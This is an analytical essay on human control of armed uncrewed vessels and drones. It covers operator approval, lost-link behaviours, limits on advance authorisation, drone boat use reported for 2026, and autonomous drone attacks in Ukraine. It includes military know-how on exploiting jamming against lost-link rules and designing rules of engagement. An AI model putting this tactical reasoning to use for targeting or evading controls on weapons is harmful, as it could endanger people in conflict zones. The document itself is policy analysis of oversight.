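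Finally, the person has to be free to refuse. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes of the Gettysburg shooting. The Navy uses the term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Arkhipov, if the story is right, had the rank to refuse and a rule that made his refusal binding, but a junior operator facing a countdown, a high-confidence label and an impatient commander has neither.

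Superiors influence how free operators feel to refuse a recommendation by what they punish. Crist censured the Vincennes's adviser for passing on reports he had not checked, but the defence secretary had the censure withdrawn. If operators expect trouble for a wrong refusal but not for a wrong approval, most will learn to approve. A navy can check its records for this pattern. If an operator has approved thousands of recommendations and refused none, even the false ones planted in exercises, the approval step is slowing the response without making it safer.

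## What can a commander authorise in advance when communications may fail?

An operator can approve or veto a shot only while the link to the uncrewed vessel works. Close to an adversary's forces, the link may fail for minutes or days, and the vessel then follows earlier orders. A commander can safely authorise many actions in advance, including avoiding collisions, retreating and releasing decoys. Force against people is much harder to authorise in advance during a crisis, because the decision depends on what a foreign captain is about to do, which the captain may not have decided when the vessel left port.

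### How a link fails

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US chief of naval operations, accepts that uncrewed systems may have proved themselves on land in Ukraine. But he told a conference in Venice in October 2026 to "go try pulling that off" across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific, Shephard reported. Communication at that distance is difficult because the vessel depends on a relay, and an adversary can jam a satellite or drive off a relay aircraft. The distance itself adds little delay, since a signal relayed by a satellite 36,000 kilometres up takes about a quarter of a second each way.

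A jammer drowns out a signal at the receiver. If a warship jams the USV's receiver, the operator may still see the camera picture, but orders cannot get through. If the adversary jams the satellite that carries the USV's pictures, the operator loses the picture, though an order sent by another route may still arrive. Without the picture, the operator can safely order the USV to hold fire or withdraw, but has no basis for approving a shot.

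A navy may also cut the link deliberately, keeping radio silence for hours because transmissions help an enemy locate its ships. A silent USV can still receive a broadcast order to stop, but it cannot acknowledge it without transmitting, so the commander will not know whether the order arrived.

Jamming also gives armed forces a reason to do without the operator. In LB.ua's Ukrainian interview *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development", 2026), Maksym Savanevskyi explains why jamming may lose its effect on drones that guide themselves.

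Finally, someone has to decide how long the software should go without a signal before it treats the link as lost. With a ten-second limit, a wave over the antenna could interrupt the mission, but with a ten-minute limit, a USV at 20 knots will travel more than 3 nautical miles on old orders before it reacts.

### Five lost-link behaviours

The US Navy does not appear to have published what its drone boats do when they lose contact. Designers have five basic options.

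| Behaviour | Advantage | Danger near an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The USV moves away from foreign forces, and the navy gets it back | The adversary can end the mission by jamming, and may predict the route home |
| Loiter | Operators have time to restore the link and know where to look | A vessel circling in one place is easy to seize and may get in a formation's way |
| Hold fire | The USV kills nobody while unsupervised | The adversary can disarm it by jamming, then attack it or a ship it protects |
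| Continue | Short interruptions do not matter, and jamming achieves little | The USV acts on an old picture, and nobody answers a foreign crew's calls |
| Disable itself | The adversary captures fewer secrets or working weapons | A false alarm wastes the vessel, a drifting hull endangers shipping, and explosives could kill a boarding party |

An adversary can use jamming to drive off an armed USV that is set to return as soon as it loses its link, even though returning at once seems the most cautious option. Suppose the USV turns for home at 20 knots when the jamming starts, while the warships sail on at 20 knots in the opposite direction. After ten minutes the gap has grown by almost 7 nautical miles. If the link then recovers and the USV follows at 25 knots, it needs 80 minutes to catch up. The warships could therefore keep it from ever catching up by jamming for ten minutes every hour.

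The USV also needs an accurate position to return safely. An adversary who jams the radio link may also jam satellite navigation, or transmit false signals that make the vessel calculate a position miles from its true one. It could then enter the adversary's territorial sea on its way home. The USV needs a second way to fix its position, such as comparing its radar picture with a chart, and it should stop and loiter if the two positions don't match.

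Holding fire applies to the weapons and can be combined with any of the other four. A USV following warships in a crisis could sensibly hold fire as soon as the link fails, drop back several miles, and keep following at that distance for perhaps half an hour. If the link is still down, the USV would go home by a route that varies and stays outside territorial waters. With this combination, a short burst of jamming achieves little, and the warships see the USV backing away.

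A vessel that disables itself should erase its codes and lock its missiles rather than sink itself, because sinking could kill someone on board whom the software had not detected. Self-destruction may also fail, as it did on the first TAGBOARD flight over China.

### The limits of an advance authorisation

Lost-link behaviour determines what the vessel does by default. An advance authorisation adds specific permissions, and it needs six limits:

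- The target class describes what the system may act against, such as missiles flying towards it.
- The area is where it may do so.
- The duration is how long it may search or act once it has started.
- The number of engagements caps how often it may fire.
- The abort conditions are events that end the permission at once.
- The expiry is the time on the clock after which the permission is void, even if the system has never used it.

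A limit on how long a search lasts is easy to confuse with an expiry time for the authorisation. Suppose a commander approves a 20-minute search at noon, but a fault delays the launch until 3 p.m. The search still lasts 20 minutes, but the commander's information about the traffic is three hours old. An expiry time of 12.30 would prevent the launch.

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, gives examples of limits on area and target. A weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex resembles artillery fired at the same ground. A weapon can also be limited to targets with a "signature" seldom found among civilian objects, such as an enemy radar's emissions. Both limits work better on land or in open war than around warships in a crisis, because ships move in and out of any area at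 sea and a signature does not reveal intent.

Time and area also interact, because the area a ship could have reached grows with the square of the time since its position was last known. After ten minutes, a ship travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 79 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area is about 2,800 square nautical miles, so an unexpected ferry could have come from an area 36 times as large.

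A cap on engagements limits the damage from a repeated mistake. If each shot had an independent 5% chance of hitting the wrong target, eight shots would have a 34% chance of including at least one error. In practice the errors may not be independent. Software that misidentifies one fishing boat as a missile craft may misidentify the whole fleet, and a limit of one engagement would stop it after the first boat.

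The machine must be able to check each limit by itself. "Stop if civilians may be in danger" is a sound instruction for an officer but almost useless to software. Software can check a rule such as "stop if any vessel broadcasting a civilian identity is within 3 nautical miles", although this rule misses a small boat with no transmitter. If the software cannot check a limit, for example because it can no longer determine its position, it should treat the permission as withdrawn.

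### An approval overtaken by a ceasefire

A target can satisfy every limit even though the commander no longer wants to attack it. The United States gave the example of a ceasefire negotiated after authorisation but before engagement. It said an attack on an authorised target could then count as an "unintended engagement", the term it also uses for accidental attacks on civilians or friendly forces.

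Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot finish within the intended time to stop or get further operator input, but this does not cover changes that happen within that time. If the commander allowed an hour and a ceasefire begins after ten minutes, a weapon that has lost communications could still attack in the remaining fifty, because its sensors detect the same ship in the same place and cannot detect an agreement between governments.

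Events off Iran in 2026 show how quickly an authorisation can become outdated. The United States blockaded Iranian ports from 13 April to 18 June, and its forces disabled nine ships that did not comply, according to *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time* (Altman, 2026). On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum extending their ceasefire by 60 days. By 12 July American forces were striking dozens of Iranian targets, and the blockade resumed on 14 July. Suppose that on 17 June a commander had given a drone boat three days' authority to disable blockade runners, and the boat had then lost contact. On 19 June it could have attacked a ship that the United States had decided to let through.

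A commander can grant a permission that lapses unless it is renewed. If a ceasefire begins at a random moment during a 12-hour authorisation, the permission will remain in force for another six hours on average. If the permission lasts 30 minutes and the commander renews it each time it expires, the average falls to 15 minutes and the maximum to 30. The renewal message must carry a code that an adversary cannot copy.

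The adversary can disarm the vessel by blocking the renewals. This risk is acceptable for a USV on its own, since the earlier comparison favoured holding fire over shooting to save an empty vessel. It is much more serious for a USV that protects a crewed ship. In that case, a commander might set a longer expiry for shooting at missiles and keep the short one for everything else.

### American drone boats in 2026

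The US armed forces used drone boats for patrols, a strike and live-fire exercises in 2026. Public accounts identify the boats and most of the targets but rarely explain what the operators approved.

In March the Pentagon confirmed that uncrewed GARC speedboats were patrolling as part of the war with Iran. According to Jeans, this was the first time the US had confirmed using uncrewed boats in an active conflict, and he found no sign that they had attacked anything. The Pentagon gave hours and distances for the patrols but did not say who controlled the boats or what the boats were supposed to do if they lost contact.

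On 12 July three Corsairs, drone boats made by the American company Saronic, struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. CENTCOM called it the first American use of sea drones in combat. Altman reports that CENTCOM's video appears to show a boat attacking a midget submarine on the dock. A naval base doesn't move, so planners could have chosen and examined the target before launch. But CENTCOM did not disclose whether anyone steered the boats on the final approach, whether operators could have called them back, or who approved the submarine as a target, and the video does not show any of this.

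Five days later, during the RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii, a GARC attacked the Peleliu, a decommissioned amphibious assault ship. More is known about the people involved this time. EIN Presswire's *USVDIV-32 conducts a live-fire exercise at RIMPAC 2026* (2026), a copy of a Navy announcement, reports that operators at a centre on the island of Kauai took control after the boat was launched at sea. They carried out the transit, identification and engagement, with a sailor, Logan Moore, "at the helm". The Peleliu sank more than 50 nautical miles from the island, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Partner Nations conduct SINKEX during RIMPAC 26* (2026), so the operators were probably well beyond direct radio range.

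An unnamed source quoted in *Navy's GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu* (Newdick, 2026) emphasised instead that the boat used a "full autonomy package", Anduril's Lattice software. Both accounts can be true. The software may have steered while Moore chose the target and approved the attack, or Moore may have done little more than start it. The exercise also provides little evidence about lost links, since none of the accounts mentions jamming and the target was an empty ship.

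In another RIMPAC test, a 20-metre Saildrone vessel fired two missiles while working with the Theodore Roosevelt's strike group. Baird Maritime's *Autonomous missile platform tested during US Navy exercise* reports that the vessel acted on data about a target standing in for a fast boat, using the Navy's "adjunct remote engagement system". The system's name suggests that someone elsewhere ordered the shots, but the report does not identify that person or explain whether they could have stopped the second missile after the first was fired.

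The boats' roles are also changing quickly. Sarah Weinstein, who commands the unit that attacked the Peleliu, said that the GARC began with "a limited skill set" and that her sailors had since used it for escort and surveillance (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). An authorisation should name the payload as well as the boat, so that approval to send a patrol boat near a foreign frigate does not carry over when the same boat returns with explosives.

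### Reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine still attack targets that a person has picked. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, an operator designates the target and software guides the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones that had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the operator's decision has little time to go out of date.

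Two reported attacks went further. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that a military unit had tested fully autonomous drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that there were ten quadcopters. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), they flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He said there was no video and no connection to the drones.

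Judged by the six limits, this authorisation confined the drones to an area but, by his account, put almost no restriction on what they could attack inside it. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a drone that attacks everything it finds would not spare them. Nobody could have called the drones off either.

The evidence that the test killed anyone is weak. The unit sent piloted drones afterwards, which found what Kokhanovskyy described as a couple of soldiers and a truck, but he was not there and nobody has released a recording. Other weapons could have killed the soldiers, since this part of the front was heavily contested. The ministry did not answer questions about the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed.

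The second case has better evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it then chose its exact target, probably a propane tank, by itself. They found an Nvidia minicomputer but no antenna for contacting an operator. They could also read the code, which they said listed the types of target the drone was trained to attack.

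Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the photographs are of similar drones. The rest of the account comes from officials and experts on one side of the war, who may be right but have a stake in the story.

Even if every detail of the account is correct, a human veto might not have saved the three victims. They died because the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, and a piloted drone could have done the same. The most serious mistake, or crime, came before launch, when the people who launched the drone chose a civilian site in a city. An operator with the same orders would probably have approved the propane tank as a target.

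Ukraine's rules are unclear. Defence company sources told reporters in June that the authorities forbid AI in the final stage of an attack, according to Lrytas. A Ukrainian major said his unit always keeps a person in the process. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, later said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, Meduza reported. The ban may exempt tests, or the government may have changed it over the summer.

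### When the controlling ship is lost

A link can also fail because the adversary has sunk the ship at the other end. The uncrewed surface vessel (USV) cannot distinguish this from a jammed satellite or a blown fuse, because in each case it stops receiving signals.

Another controller can take over steering fairly easily. At RIMPAC, operators on Kauai took control of a boat that others had launched at sea, and a navy could keep a centre ashore ready to do the same in a crisis. Taking over the authority to use force is harder, because the new controller needs to know what the previous commander had permitted, what information that decision was based on, and whether a superior has since changed it.

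Before the mission, a navy can name two or three successors to the commander, in order, and give each of them the codes and a copy of every standing authorisation. Steering should pass to the first successor who makes contact. Permission to use force should stay suspended until that officer has reviewed the current situation and confirmed the permission. This follows the rule for cargo ships that an incoming master needs time to understand the situation. If two officers both claim control, the uncrewed surface vessel should obey an order to stop from either of them but ignore any order to fire.

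The drawback is that the USV's missiles would be unavailable just after an attack on the fleet, when an admiral may want them most. A navy could accept that delay, or let political leaders decide in advance that a confirmed attack on a crewed ship widens the successor's authority. It should not program the USV to treat a loss of communications as confirmation of an attack, because enemy jamming or a broken antenna could then cause it to fire.

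### Is command before launch enough?

Some writers argue that people can exercise all the judgement they need before launch. The phrase "meaningful human command" expresses this view, in contrast to the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. Deveraux argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. He quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who worked on the ethics of AI, as saying that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop".

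Deveraux would accept a launch order only if a staff trained and certified to use autonomous weapons had planned the attack, worked through a checklist and set restrictions suited to the mission. Commanders would answer for the result, and the armed forces would investigate mistakes and record them in a database like the one for aviation accidents. On this view, planning an attack carefully involves more judgement than approving a strike while tired. The United States made a similar point in 2018, when it said that an operator who reflexively approves every recommended strike exercises little judgement. The mistaken approvals aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg lend this view some support.

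Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that control through advance instructions can be an illusion. Once the adversary jams a drone's communications, the drone can follow only the instructions it received before launch. Its AI model was trained to recognise a category of target, but not on the actual object it will hit, and without a link nobody can verify what the drone attacked, even afterwards. He doubts that a court would convict the commander if the deaths were unforeseeable, since international criminal law requires intent. The International Committee of the Red Cross also emphasises that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

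Deveraux's supporters could reply, as some experts told Kramer, that weapons with AI are safer than shells and unguided bombs because they can at least examine a target before striking it. This reply, like the legal case for judging an attack in advance, is more convincing for short flights than for long searches.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how likely the situation is to change between the decision and the strike. If important changes occur at random, on average once every T hours, the chance of at least one during a wait of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/T). Suppose that such changes occur on average every ten hours in a crisis, and every 500 hours for a fixed military target in open war. In the crisis, the chance of a change is about 3% over 20 minutes and 45% over six hours. For the fixed target, it is only about 1% over six hours. These rates are invented, but they suggest why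 planning before launch could be enough for a strike on a naval base but not for an armed patrol.

Hostile intent is also hard to plan for, because a commander cannot know a decision that a foreign captain has not yet made. The commander can authorise a response to an act that sensors can recognise, such as a missile in flight, but cannot judge beforehand what an unusual turn by a frigate will mean.

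### Orders for the armed vessel

The next table applies this reasoning to the armed USV following an adversary's warships during a crisis. The times and distances are illustrative, and a navy would set its own to suit its vessel and rules of engagement.

| Action | Can a commander authorise it in advance? | Who authorises it | Expiry | Default if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or stopping to avoid a collision | Yes | Unit commander | End of mission | Continue |
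| Following the warships from at least 2 nautical miles | Yes | Theatre commander | 24 hours | Drop back to 10 nautical miles, then return after 30 minutes |
| Using cameras and passive receivers | Yes, outside territorial waters | Theatre commander | 24 hours | Record without transmitting |
| Pointing a fire-control radar at a foreign ship | No | Unit commander or higher, at the time | One use | Keep it off |
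| Feeding target data to a weapon | Yes, for named weapons and stated conditions | Theatre commander | 12 hours | Disconnect |
| Sending warnings by radio, light and sound | Yes | Unit commander | End of mission | Continue with recorded warnings |
| Releasing decoys and moving away | Yes | Unit commander | End of mission | Continue |
| Shooting down an incoming missile, if the USV has a defensive gun | Yes, if crewed aircraft cannot match the target profile | Theatre commander | 12 hours | Allow until expiry, with a cap on engagements |
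| Firing at a crewed boat, even to disable it | No | Theatre commander, at the time | One engagement, within minutes | Hold fire |
| Firing missiles at the warships | No, while the crisis lasts | Political leader, at the time | One engagement, within minutes | Hold fire |
| Erasing codes and locking the missiles | Yes | Theatre commander | End of mission | Do so if two separate sensors detect boarding |
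| Sinking the USV | Only before anyone boards | Theatre commander, on political leaders' instructions | 24 hours | Do not sink it if a boat is alongside |

Deveraux and his critics could probably agree on most of these rows, since most of the permitted actions endanger nobody. The defensive gun is more contentious. A cautious reading of Directive 3000.09 suggests that the gun should stop firing once nobody can supervise it. The table allows it to continue because a missile leaves no time for a remote decision and firing at one usually kills nobody. A navy that cannot rule out a low-flying helicopter or airliner should choose the cautious reading.

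The two views differ most over missiles fired at the warships. Deveraux's framework could allow a trained staff to plan such an attack, restrict it to the named ships and let the USV carry it out after losing contact. That would be defensible in a declared war if merchant traffic had gone and the authorisation expired after perhaps 30 minutes. During the crisis, however, the staff would have to define in advance a condition for starting a war, and the USV's software would have to recognise when it was met while the link was jammed. A government that wants to be able to strike the warships even when it cannot contact the USV should use a crewed ship or submarine, whose captain can judge what has changed since the orders arrived.
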